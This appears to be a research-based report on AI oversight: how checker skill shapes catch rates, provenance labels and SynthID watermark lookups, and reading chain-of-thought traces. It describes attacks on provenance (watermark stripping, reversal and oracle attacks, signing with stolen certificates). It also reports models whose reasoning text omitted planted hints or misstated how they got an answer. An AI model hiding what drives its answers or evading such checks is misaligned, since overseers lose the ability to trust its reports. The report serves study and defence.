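# Safeguards that depend on the skill of the person checking

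## How a check can depend on the person who makes it

Many safeguards on artificial intelligence end with a person's decision. A news editor looks up where a photograph came from, a programmer approves or refuses a command that an AI agent has proposed, and a radiologist reads a scan next to a machine's suggestion. Researchers and regulators call this human oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), warned that adding a human to an automated decision does not guarantee a better one. A lot depends on the checker, the person who inspects the output or action and decides whether to let it through.

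An experiment unrelated to AI suggests how much a check can depend on the person making it. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) asked 10 professional fact checkers, 10 history professors and 25 Stanford undergraduates to judge two websites about bullying in schools, with up to five minutes for each. Everyone had the same kind of laptop and open internet access, so they could all look a site up before trusting it. One site belonged to the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members. The other belonged to the American College of Pediatricians, a group of a few hundred that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. A correct and well-grounded verdict earned two points and a wrong one earned none. On the College's site, every fact checker scored 2, while the historians averaged 0.7 and the students 0.16. Most students judged the College the more reliable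 of the two. One fact checker spent eight seconds on its landing page before leaving to search for the organisation's name elsewhere.

### Three steps that multiply

A check stops a harm only if somebody makes the check, notices the fault and then acts on it. The chances multiply:

share of harm stopped = (chance the check happens) × (chance the checker notices the fault, given a check) × (chance the checker acts, given that they noticed)

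Because this is a product, the check can be no more effective than its weakest step. An excellent reader who opens one output in ten will stop at most about a tenth of the harm. Gaube and colleagues divide the sequence into more steps: the relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to detect it, interpret it correctly, and then have the authority and the means to intervene.

Most evidence on whether people check at all comes from asking them. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States, and many reported checking AI output, for instance against other online sources. People probably overstate how much they check. A person can also disagree with a false score and still be influenced by it, so Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, measured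 the two separately. They showed experienced teachers an AI system's scores for teaching videos, including some scores they had falsified, and recorded whether the teachers disagreed with a false score and whether the teachers' own scores moved towards it.

### Counting what a checker stops

Two numbers describe a checker's record. The catch rate is the share of bad items the checker rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of good items the checker rejects. Rejecting a bad item requires noticing the problem and acting on it, so the catch rate covers both steps together.

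Here is an illustrative case with invented numbers. An AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are harmful and 980 are fine.

| Checker | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Harmful outputs stopped | Good outputs wrongly flagged | Harmful outputs stopped if only half get a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90% | 5% | 18 | 49 | 9 |
| Novice | 30% | 10% | 6 | 98 | 3 |

An expert who checks only half the outputs still stops more harm than a novice who checks them all. About 27% of the expert's flags are on harmful outputs, compared with 6% of the novice's, so whoever receives the novice's flags might stop reading them. Overall accuracy does not reflect these differences. The expert is right about 949 of the 1,000 outputs, while someone who approves everything without looking is right about 980.

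A skill curve plots the share of harm a safeguard stops against the skill of the checker. Its low end, the floor, is the protection that remains when the checker has no relevant skill or pays no attention. A safeguard has graceful degradation if the curve falls gradually to a useful floor instead of dropping to nothing. Wineburg and McGrew's website task had almost no floor, at least for the College's site.

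### Seeing the difference and drawing the line

A novice with a low catch rate might be unable to tell good from bad, or might be able to tell but reluctant to object. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick a signal out of noise, separates these two causes. Sensitivity is how different good and bad items look to the checker, and the response threshold is how much evidence of trouble the checker wants before rejecting something. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

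Both follow from the catch rate and the false alarm rate. Let z turn a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 1.28 and 10% becomes about −1.28. Then:

sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

threshold = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The expert in the table has a sensitivity of about 2.9 and a threshold of about 0.2, compared with about 0.8 and about 0.9 for the novice. The novice is therefore worse at telling bad outputs from good ones and also needs stronger evidence before objecting. Telling the novice to be more suspicious would lower the threshold but leave the sensitivity unchanged. To catch 90% of the bad outputs, as the expert does, the novice would also have to reject 70% of the good ones, or 686 outputs.

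*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out how the right threshold for objecting to an output depends on how common harm is and how bad each kind of mistake is. If 20 in 1,000 outputs are harmful, the odds are 49 to 1 that any given output is fine. A checker who considers both mistakes equally bad should then object only if the evidence is at least 49 times likelier to come from a harmful output than from a good one. If missing a harmful output is 49 times as bad as objecting to a good one, the checker should object whenever the evidence is likelier to come from a harmful output.

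Thresholds can move without anybody intending it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models check restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a deliberate error. They kept the recommendations and the evidence fixed but made the attached account of how the assistant had reached its answer longer and more thorough-sounding. The models caught nearly every error throughout, but the most susceptible one went from wrongly rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a change in threshold with no loss of sensitivity, which seems right, although a catch rate near 100% leaves little room to see sensitivity change. People's thresholds may shift in a similar way. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual measures of AI-assisted decisions, accuracy and agreement with the AI, don't reveal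 when the design of the assistance has changed how much evidence a person asks for.

### Four things called skill

So far this report has treated skill as a single number, but people use the word for at least four different things, and a checker can have one without the others.

A check can depend on how well the person knows the subject. Wineburg and McGrew cite a study in which car enthusiasts were better at finding errors in Wikipedia than people who knew less about cars. It can also depend on how well the person uses the tool. The historians evaluate sources for a living but still did much worse than the fact checkers, largely because of their technique. Stanford News' *Stanford scholars observe 'experts' to see how they evaluate the credibility* (2017) describes historians and students who did leave the website but then forgot to put quotation marks around a phrase, or clicked on whatever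 ranked highest. The fact checkers read through the search results before they clicked on anything.

A check also depends on the checker's attention, which expertise cannot replace. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets that reward quick acceptance make the problem worse. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even against available evidence, also weakens the check.

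A check can also depend on whether the person making it recognizes the limits of their own skill. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, had non-specialists answer difficult exam questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. When the group's pooled answer carried the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, proposes a sensible rule for mathematics students: how far you can verify an AI's work should limit how much of it you delegate. But students can follow this rule only if they know how much they can verify, and Osano also says that novices cannot detect an error in fluent, confident output.

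### Checks that nobody can do, and checks that backfire

Experts can do the website task and novices mostly can't, so training novices or sending the work to experts should help. On other tasks, expertise makes little difference. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review of attempts to tell AI-made content from human work, includes a study of 63 university lecturers who recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and mistook 36% of human-written ones for AI. In a smaller study, eight spine surgeons could not tell which applicants' personal statements AI had written, so giving the check to a more senior surgeon would not help.

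A check that seems impossible may only require a different skill. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises experiments in which 4,600 people spotted AI-written self-descriptions 50–52% of the time, about the same as chance, and other work in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. It also cites a study in which people who use language models daily for writing identified AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy. This check requires familiarity with how the models write, which is a different skill from a surgeon's knowledge of spines. When accuracy doesn't rise with skill, researchers may just have measured the wrong skill.

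At worst, a check leaves an unskilled person worse off than no check at all. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) asked Americans to judge recent news articles and encouraged some of them to search online first, which is standard media-literacy advice. The searchers were 19% more likely to rate a false article as true. In a second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. After searching, 17.6% of those who had correctly called a false article false switched to calling it true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it switched the other way. A repeat with the same articles three to six months after publication gave much the same result, so a lack of early fact-checks can't fully explain the effect. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality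 sites. Searching also raised belief in true stories from low-quality outlets, so it seems to have made people more willing to accept articles rather than better or worse at spotting false ones.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, along with an AI model's answer to each. The freelancers knew that most but not all of the answers were right (the true figure was 75%). After about 20 minutes of online research per question, they were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Their final accuracy was 73–74%, about what they would have scored by accepting every answer.

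### Measuring a checker

To measure a catch rate, somebody has to know where the faults are, and the simplest way is to insert them deliberately, as planted errors. Dong and colleagues altered 34 of the 120 scores that their AI judge had given, each by at least two points on a five-point scale, and told the 12 experts only that the AI could be wrong. The experts rated how far they agreed with each score. If one planted error and one sound score were picked at random, there was about a 77% chance that the experts had agreed less with the planted error, where guessing would give 50% and perfect detection 100%. This figure measures sensitivity, which is how well the experts told the two apart, regardless of where they would have drawn the line for rejecting a score.

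The 77% catch rate is probably too high an estimate for real errors. The researchers kept only the 26 planted errors that a viewer could verify from the video itself, and dropped any that required outside knowledge or on which expert opinion was unclear. Real errors aren't screened this way. Planted errors also tend to be far more common than real ones. A sensible threshold depends on how common errors are, so a catch rate measured when more than a quarter of the items are bad may not hold when 2% are.

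Planting errors can also favour one kind of fault over another. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran AI reviewers over them. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that none caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake, so a test that only inserted mistakes would have missed this weakness. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a reviewer that objected to every sentence would have got a perfect score.

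To study checks where the checker is weaker than the AI, researchers use a method called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. They choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then use the checking procedure being tested to try to get reliable answers from the model. The experts give no help and only mark the results at the end. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a common stand-in, in which the non-expert is a judge who has not read a short story and the expert is someone who has. If the procedure helps the judge answer as reliably as the reader, that is some evidence that it could help experts get reliable answers beyond their own ability.

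Bowman and colleagues ran the first such experiment, with plain conversation as the procedure. On the exam questions, people scored 57% alone, the model scored 66% at best, and people with the model scored 75%, against an estimated 90% for experts. The researchers acknowledge taking some shortcuts. They used an existing answer key in place of experts and showed participants the correct answer after each question, so participants didn't have to do the hard part, which is working out whether their method was any good. The researchers also excluded two of the ten participants for being too skilled, since one had scored 84% on the exam questions unaided and the other 89% on a timed reading test. Excluding them was reasonable for sandwiching, but it means the experiment covers only part of the range of skill.

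People can also get a good sandwiching result without checking the model well. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the exam data, they found that participants did worse on questions where they had talked to the model for more than one turn. This fits a simple strategy of answering from your own knowledge when you can and otherwise accepting the model's answer. That strategy beats both the person alone and the model alone only while people know things the model doesn't. In a new experiment with 192 people, the questions were chosen to be hard for anyone without specialist knowledge. People with a model scored 71%, and the model alone scored 75%.

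Researchers have since extended sandwiching to open-ended work. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), users without enough software expertise steer a model through a development task, and an expert assesses the result. The expert has to judge it against what the user intended, but *Empirical Progress on Debate* warns that an overseer sees only what a person asked for, which may not be what that person wanted.

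## Looking up where an image or video came from

Anyone who doubts a picture online can now try to look up its origin. In October 2026 Google opened a website where people can upload an image, video or sound file to check for a hidden mark that several companies' AI tools add. Other tools read Content Credentials, signed records of a file's origin and edits. Their format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Google, Meta, Sony and the Associated Press.

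With these lookups, viewers don't have to hunt for garbled text or strange hands, but they still have to know that the tools exist, pick the right one and understand the result. To see how this can go wrong, suppose someone asks Google's Gemini for a photograph of a collapsed bridge and posts it on a social network as that morning's news.

### The signed record and the hidden mark

When Gemini makes a picture, Google's software attaches a manifest, the record behind a Content Credential. The manifest names the tool that made the picture and lists any edits. It also contains a hash, a short code computed from the file, which would be different if anyone changed the picture. Google then signs the manifest with a cryptographic key. A program can later validate the manifest by checking that the signature is genuine, that the signer is on a list of trusted signers, and that a new hash of the file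 matches the one in the manifest.

If all three tests succeed, the viewer knows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, stresses that this does not prove the content true. For example, a real photograph used in an experiment in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) shows a meteor above a volcano. It spread online with the claim that the meteor had flown into the crater. That claim would have been false even if the photograph had carried a valid credential, because the camera angle created the impression and the meteor probably fell about 10 km away.

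Google's software also adds a watermark called SynthID, which changes the pixels slightly in a pattern that people can't see but a detector can find. A screenshot discards the manifest, which is attached to the file, but the watermark usually survives because it is part of the picture. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao use SynthID too. When Google DeepMind tested a version made for outside partners, its detector found 99.72% of the marked images even after the worst distortions the researchers tried, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The next-best method found 83.37%.

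Somebody who tries to remove a watermark is more likely to succeed than these figures suggest. Young and colleagues cite work in which researchers removed invisible watermarks almost perfectly, with little damage to the image or sound. The watermark also contains less information than the manifest. It shows that AI made or edited some of the file, but not whether AI invented the whole bridge or removed a lamp post from a real photograph. Some watermarks contain an identification number that leads to a stored copy of the manifest, so a tool can recover the full record after somebody has stripped it from the file.

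### What platforms do with the record

The bridge picture is now posted to a social network, which may discard its manifest. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube gave users any notice, and they had to click on the video's description to find it.

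That was a single video. The publication Indicator ran a larger test in October 2025, with 516 posts of AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. When Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, most platforms had improved:

| Platform | Share of AI posts labelled, March 2026 |
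|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about half |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Some of the failures began before the upload. Meta's own generator did not seem to add Content Credentials, so platforms had no record to read. The device used for the upload also affected whether a label appeared. These were favourable conditions, because Indicator used well-known companies' tools and did not hide the files' origin, while someone who wants to deceive can choose a generator that adds no marks.

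A viewer therefore needs to know that a missing label doesn't prove an image is real. In its guidance for designers, C2PA warns that once some pictures have an AI label, people may assume the rest are real. Anyone who assumed this on Instagram would have accepted 90 of Indicator's 105 images as real.

### How people interpret the labels

Feng and colleagues ran an early test of what viewers do with a record of an image or video's history when the platform keeps and displays it. They showed 595 people in the United States and Britain a mock Twitter feed of nine images and videos, mostly taken from real posts that fact checkers had investigated. Participants rated their agreement with a claim about each item on a five-point scale. They then saw the same feed again with an icon on each item that opened its history.

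The history helped with composites, which are fakes assembled from several pictures. Average belief in the false claims about them fell by 0.8 to 0.9 points. Part of that drop might have come from looking at the pictures a second time, since everybody saw the plain feed first. But belief in accurate claims barely changed when the records looked normal.

For about half the participants, the researchers marked some of the records "incomplete" or "invalid". A record can become incomplete when someone resizes a photograph in software that does not support the standard. These marks lowered people's belief in genuine pictures. For one genuine news photograph, belief in an accurate description fell by 1.16 points more among people who saw an "invalid" record than among those who saw a normal one. An "incomplete" mark on another news photograph lowered belief by 0.43 points. Participants treated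 a problem with the record as a problem with the picture, yet they rated their understanding of the icons at 4.1 out of 5. One participant suggested replacing "incomplete credentials" with something more damning, such as "unreliable source".

A smaller experiment from 2025 found that many participants misunderstood what a label referred to. In *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System*, Forstner, Lysova and colleagues had 202 people choose and read articles on a mock news site. One group saw no labels, one saw a C2PA label under the pictures, and two saw versions of a new "Image Trust Score", a letter grade modelled on European food labels. Among those who saw labels, 44% thought the label rated the article's trustworthiness, although it concerned only the image. People have similarly taken the padlock in a web browser to mean that a website was honest, when it showed only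 that the connection was encrypted.

The ratings fit this misreading, since all three labels raised trust in the articles but none significantly raised trust in the images. With only about 50 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on image trust. The clearest warning for designers is that only 2–6% of participants, depending on the label, clicked to find out what it meant.

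The largest study, *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026), is easy to over-interpret. It surveyed 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway. Each person saw previews of six articles from two news outlets in their own country, one highly trusted by the public and one less trusted. The picture had no label, a logo, a short summary of its source, or a full record with verification details and edits. Compared with no label, the logo, summary and full record raised trust in the outlet by 0.13, 0.29 and 0.50 points on a seven-point scale. The full record also raised the perceived credibility of the images by 0.77 points.

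Trattner and colleagues deliberately left out AI-generated images and used only stock and editorial photographs, so the study can't show whether labels help people tell real pictures from fake ones. A label that made people trust everything would have produced the same result. When outlets had not published some detail of a picture's history, the researchers supplied one, and they used the same placeholder text to describe the edits throughout. That was reasonable for a study of trust, but it means trust rose partly in response to details that participants couldn't check and nobody had verified. An equally detailed label written by a forger might raise trust by the same half-point.

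### Running the lookup and reading the result

The person looking at the bridge picture sees no label and decides to check. They can upload it to the Gemini app and ask whether AI made it. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* gives a limit of about ten image checks a day and recommends cropping screenshots tightly around the picture. According to the same page, Gemini recognises watermarks only on the output of Google's own tools. The public SynthID Detector covers all four companies, and OpenAI has previewed a separate tool for its own images. A viewer who checked a ChatGPT picture only in Gemini might therefore miss a watermark that the SynthID Detector would find.

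Gemini's answer also needs interpretation. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that Gemini looks for the watermark and also uses its own reasoning. The viewer has to keep the two apart, because a watermark test with a very low false alarm rate and a chatbot's opinion of a picture deserve different amounts of trust. Results for video are even harder to interpret. In an example from Google, Gemini finds SynthID in the audio between 10 and 20 seconds and none in the visuals. That could mean an AI voice over real footage, or footage from another company's generator with a soundtrack made by Google's.

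Most of the knowledge that a lookup requires is about what each result does and doesn't establish:

| Result | What the viewer can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid credential from a trusted signer | The file has not changed since the signer described it | Whether the description and the caption are true |
| Incomplete credential | The record does not cover some change to the file | Whether the change matters |
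| No credential | Almost nothing | Whether the file ever had one |
| SynthID found | A participating company's AI very probably made or edited some of the file | How much, and whether it changed the meaning |
| SynthID not found | Little | Whether another company's AI made the file, or heavy editing hid the mark |

Of the results in the last two rows, a detected mark is much stronger evidence that AI was involved than an undetected one is that the picture is real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a viewer thinks a picture is as likely to be AI-made as real, that 40% of the AI pictures in circulation have a readable SynthID mark, and that the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of real ones. If the detector finds a mark, the chance that AI was involved rises from 50% to over 99%. If it finds none, the chance falls only to about 38%, so someone who takes "not detected" to mean "real" would be wrong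 more than a third of the time.

Google's explanations differ on what a missing watermark means. Google says on its help page that it means Google's AI did not make or edit the file, but concedes further down that a detector may miss the mark after many alterations. The public detector's instructions, which Rijo quotes, are more careful. They warn that the site "is not a general AI detector" and advise people to collect more than one piece of evidence.

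### Why nobody knows how often people check

In May 2026 IT Brief New Zealand reported that, according to Google, the company had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos and people had used the check in the Gemini app 50 million times. That is about one check for every 2,000 marked files, but this ratio is not a usage rate.

Some of the 50 million checks were of real photographs or pictures from other companies' generators, and one person may have made many of the checks. The 100 billion files include pictures that only their creator ever saw. A fake seen by ten million people counts as one file, although all ten million had a chance to check it. Calculating a usage rate would require counting how often people came across a picture whose origin mattered and how often they then looked it up.

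Rijo cites a newer figure from Google of one million verification requests a day. This shows that demand has grown, but like the earlier figures, it doesn't show what people concluded from the result or whether they then decided not to share the picture. Google has published part of what is needed to estimate the first of the three steps described in the first section, the chance that a check happens, and nothing about the other two.

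### From the file's origin to the truth of the story

If the detector finds a watermark in the bridge picture, the viewer has good reason not to treat it as a photograph of the event. But a bridge may still have collapsed that morning, and somebody may have used AI to illustrate the story. Conversely, a genuine photograph of a bridge that collapsed years ago could have a valid credential and still mislead anyone who believed the new caption.

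Viewers have to look beyond the file to answer the question they probably care about. Google's help page suggests a reverse image search, which finds other copies of a picture and may show that it is older than the caption claims. This resembles lateral reading, the habit of leaving an unfamiliar page to see what other sources say about it. That habit distinguished the fact checkers from the other participants in Wineburg and McGrew's experiment.

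Telling people to search does not necessarily give them that habit, and it backfired when Aslett and colleagues tried it. Someone who searches for the words of the bridge caption could also become more convinced by it, since the first results may be pages that repeat it. A reverse image search matches pictures instead of words, so it might avoid some of this, but neither experiment tested one. The viewer would still have to judge which of the matching pages to believe.

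### How much should the public see?

C2PA and Microsoft have both tried to design displays for people who know little about provenance. C2PA's guidance recommends four levels of detail, so casual viewers can stop at the first and people with more time or skill can go further. The first level is a small icon showing that the file has Content Credentials. The second is a short summary that gives the signer's name and how the file originated. The third is the full history of edits and source material. The fourth contains all the technical data, usually in a separate tool for journalists, forensic experts and lawyers.

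C2PA generally prefers to show a flawed record with a warning rather than hide it. For example, if a photographer signs a picture in the camera and then lightly edits it in unsupported software, a site might show the camera's record with a note that it is incomplete. C2PA would hide a record, or replace it with an error message, only if the record itself is malformed or someone has tampered with it.

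Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only results that justify high confidence. They examined 60 combinations of results that a tool could get from a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint, which is a code for finding similar-looking files in a database. Only 20 justified high confidence. In these, either the file still has a valid manifest and the hashes match, or the manifest is missing but a watermark leads to a stored copy whose hash matches the file. If a public tool does show weaker results, it should clearly separate them from the strong ones. The researchers also recommend that companies give forensic investigators access to the weaker signals.

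Their main reason is the "reversal attack", their term for making a real picture look fake or a fake one look real. An attacker could take a genuine photograph and erase a trivial detail with an AI tool, which would add an AI watermark. A tool that reads only the watermark would then report AI involvement, and people might dismiss real evidence. With the full manifest, a tool could display the original picture and highlight the small area that changed.

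Feng and colleagues' experiment supports part of this proposal. C2PA expects incomplete records to be common until more software supports the standard, and Feng and colleagues found that an "incomplete" mark makes people doubt honest pictures. However, they deliberately left the marks unexplained, to imitate a first encounter with them, so a clearer warning might cause less doubt.

The strict rule can also withhold the most useful fact available. If somebody takes a screenshot of the bridge picture, the hash no longer matches, but the detector can probably still find the watermark. Under Microsoft's rule, a public tool would then show nothing, while Google's public detector would show that it had found a watermark. Which approach protects people better depends on how often attackers discredit real photographs this way and how often people pass off AI pictures as real. Young and colleagues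 argue from constructed scenarios, not from counts of either. Hiding a watermark result seems too cautious when a tool could report that AI made or edited some part of the picture.

High confidence can also be misplaced. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who strips the marks from an AI picture, takes a screenshot of it, and uses a stolen certificate to sign the screenshot as a camera photograph. A strict tool would catch this only if someone had reported the theft and the list of trusted signers was up to date.

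A lookup that returns no result can also mislead. Most files will give no result until Content Credentials become common, and after that people may distrust genuine pictures that have none. Young and colleagues give the example of a bystander's recording of human rights abuses, and suggest that tools might eventually need to show viewers when a file's origin cannot be established. Sending weaker signals to specialists helps the person looking at the bridge picture only if a specialist examines that picture and publishes the answer in time.

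The main objection to C2PA's four levels is that few people will go past the first one. In Forstner and colleagues' experiment, almost nobody clicked for an explanation, and many of those who didn't had misunderstood the label. A design that keeps the important qualifications at the second and third levels mostly protects people who were already inclined to investigate. C2PA's guidance still lists user research as an open issue.

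A public detector also lets an attacker alter a marked picture slightly, test it, and repeat until the detector no longer finds the watermark. Young and colleagues call this an oracle attack and recommend safeguards such as multiple watermarks before a company opens its detector to everyone. Google's site has daily limits and bans bulk checking by software, which should at least slow such an attack.

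### What the law requires

Young and colleagues summarised California's AI Transparency Act in January 2026, when lawmakers were still amending it. From August 2026, the Act requires companies that provide generative AI to offer users a visible label for AI content and to add a hidden disclosure with details such as the company's name, the system's version and the date. Both must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. The companies must also give the public a tool that detects content from their own systems. The Act doesn't guarantee a single tool that covers every company, so a viewer may still have to guess which one to try.

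From January 2027 the act will also require large online platforms to detect provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, keep it where technically feasible, and let users inspect it easily. If platforms comply, they will stop discarding credentials the way they did in The Washington Post's test. From 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices sold in California will have to let users add provenance data to what they record.

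In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text, as far as is technically feasible, in a machine-readable format that lets software detect them as AI-generated or manipulated. Young and colleagues give August 2026 as the starting date and put the maximum fine at 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the mark is not a visible label, it helps a viewer only if a platform displays it or the viewer runs a tool that can read it.

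Young and colleagues think some of these rules are too demanding. Novices can already remove visible labels, and sophisticated attackers can remove the best invisible ones, so no company can make either permanent. They also worry about California's rule that platforms must show any provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard. That could include ordinary camera metadata, which is unsigned and which anyone can edit. If someone changed the date on an old photograph of a collapsed bridge, the platform would display the false date as part of the picture's history.

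## Reading a model's chain of thought

Content Credentials record where a file came from. The nearest equivalent for an AI model's answer is its chain of thought, the reasoning text the model writes before answering. Writing this text makes models more accurate on hard problems and gives people something to check. Some products show the whole text, which researchers also call a reasoning trace, while others show only a summary.

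*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, uses the Pythagorean theorem to get 13 cm, and adds the three sides to reach 30 cm.

People might read this text for different reasons. Someone looking for errors would check the arithmetic. Someone worried about bad intent would look for signs of a harmful plan, which is unlikely in a geometry problem but matters when a model controls a computer. Someone who wants to know what caused the answer would ask whether the model used the theorem or just remembered that 5, 12 and 13 are the sides of a right triangle.

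A reader can find an error in a chain of thought with only the text and some knowledge of the subject. Spotting bad intent also requires that the model wrote its intention down, and learning what caused the model's output requires that the text match the computation inside the model. A check can fail because the reader overlooks something in the text, which training the reader or improving the layout might fix. It can also fail because the text never contained the relevant fact, in which case the reader's skill makes no difference.

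### When the text leaves out the cause

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it correctly describes what produced the answer. Barez and colleagues set four requirements. Changing a step should be able to change the conclusion, the conclusion should depend on the steps, the text should leave out no critical cause, and the reasoning should meet the standards of its subject, such as logic. The text doesn't have to record every internal operation.

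Some failures leave a clue in the chain of thought. A model may miscalculate a triangle's third side as 16 cm, then use 13 cm in the sum without comment and get the right perimeter. A careful reader can spot the mismatch, although the text won't show where the 13 came from.

Other failures are invisible to someone who reads only the trace. In one set of tests, researchers slipped a suggested answer into the prompt. Of two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. A reader who suspected that the suggestion had influenced an answer would have to run the model again without it. In another case, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the carrying method that children learn at school.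 The researchers discovered that this explanation didn't match the model's actual method only by examining its internal activity.

Barez and colleagues mention a criticism that tests with planted suggestions can overstate the problem. The problem is probably also worse on easy tasks. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that a model may write its reasoning as an afterthought when it can already solve a task, but needs the text to reach the answer when the task is hard enough. If so, reading the reasoning is more useful for catching elaborate plots than for learning why a model made a quick judgement about a loan or a diagnosis.

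Many researchers rely on the text anyway. Barez and colleagues had a model classify 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought, and estimated that 21.7% built a method or safety argument on the assumption that the text reflects the model's reasoning. Among medical papers, the figure was 14 out of 35.

### Deleting a sentence to see what changes

Readers may not be able to tell which sentence in the trace affected what came next, even when one did. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg tested this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), using 15 school-level maths problems and two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3.

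The researchers split each trace into sentences and picked one as the target. They then deleted a single earlier sentence, kept the rest of the text before the target, and had the model write the target sentence again. The model always chose its most likely next word, so only the deletion could change the result. Another model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and discarded the cases in between.

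Next they showed the traces to 80 people, all native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree. Each question offered four earlier sentences, and exactly one of them would change the target if deleted. As a hint, participants saw how the replacement sentence began.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out the weekly total, which is 540 metres. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The options were:

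- A, a remark that James is doing sprints
- B, a restatement of the numbers in the problem, including the 60 metres
- C, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D, an announcement that the model would first look at the components

The correct answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice because it states the same fact as the target sentence. When the researchers deleted B, the model still wrote a sentence equivalent to the target, presumably because the original question also gives the distance. When they deleted C, the model began a different sentence, "So first, maybe I should find". C contains no information about James, but it seems to have steered the model towards listing the facts one at a time.

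Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The best score was 48%. People with a background in science, technology, engineering or maths scored 28% and the others 30%. Neither experience with AI nor time spent on a question made a significant difference. Even on the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

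The participants' average combines two very different scores, 38% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21% on Qwen-3's. The lower score is worse than guessing. Their intuitions may have helped somewhat with DeepSeek-R1's traces and misled them about Qwen-3's, although there were only about 25 questions for each model.

This result matters little for ordinary error-finding, because a reader can check that 3 × 3 × 60 makes 540 without knowing which sentence prompted which. Levy and colleagues also measured changes in the next sentence, not in the final answer, and the model would probably have reached 540 metres with or without C. The problems were easy enough that the models may not have needed the text at all. Barez and colleagues add that in tests of this kind, a trace with part removed may be unlike anything the model would write, and that alone may make the model behave oddly.

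The result matters more for anyone who reads a trace to explain a decision or find where a model went wrong. Readers of the sprint trace could easily form a plausible but wrong account of how one thought led to the next. Technical people did no better than others, but Levy and colleagues didn't train anyone for the task, so people might still learn to do better.

### Which planted errors people notice

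Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, directly measured how well people find errors in a model's reasoning. They used 400 scenarios, each with a picture, a short text and a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. They left some of the reasoning traces sound and planted one error in each of the others. Each of 800 online workers read a single trace and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. The last column below gives the sensitivity, calculated from their results with the formula in the first section.

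| Fault in the trace | Readers who reported an error | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% (false alarms) | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.7 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 |

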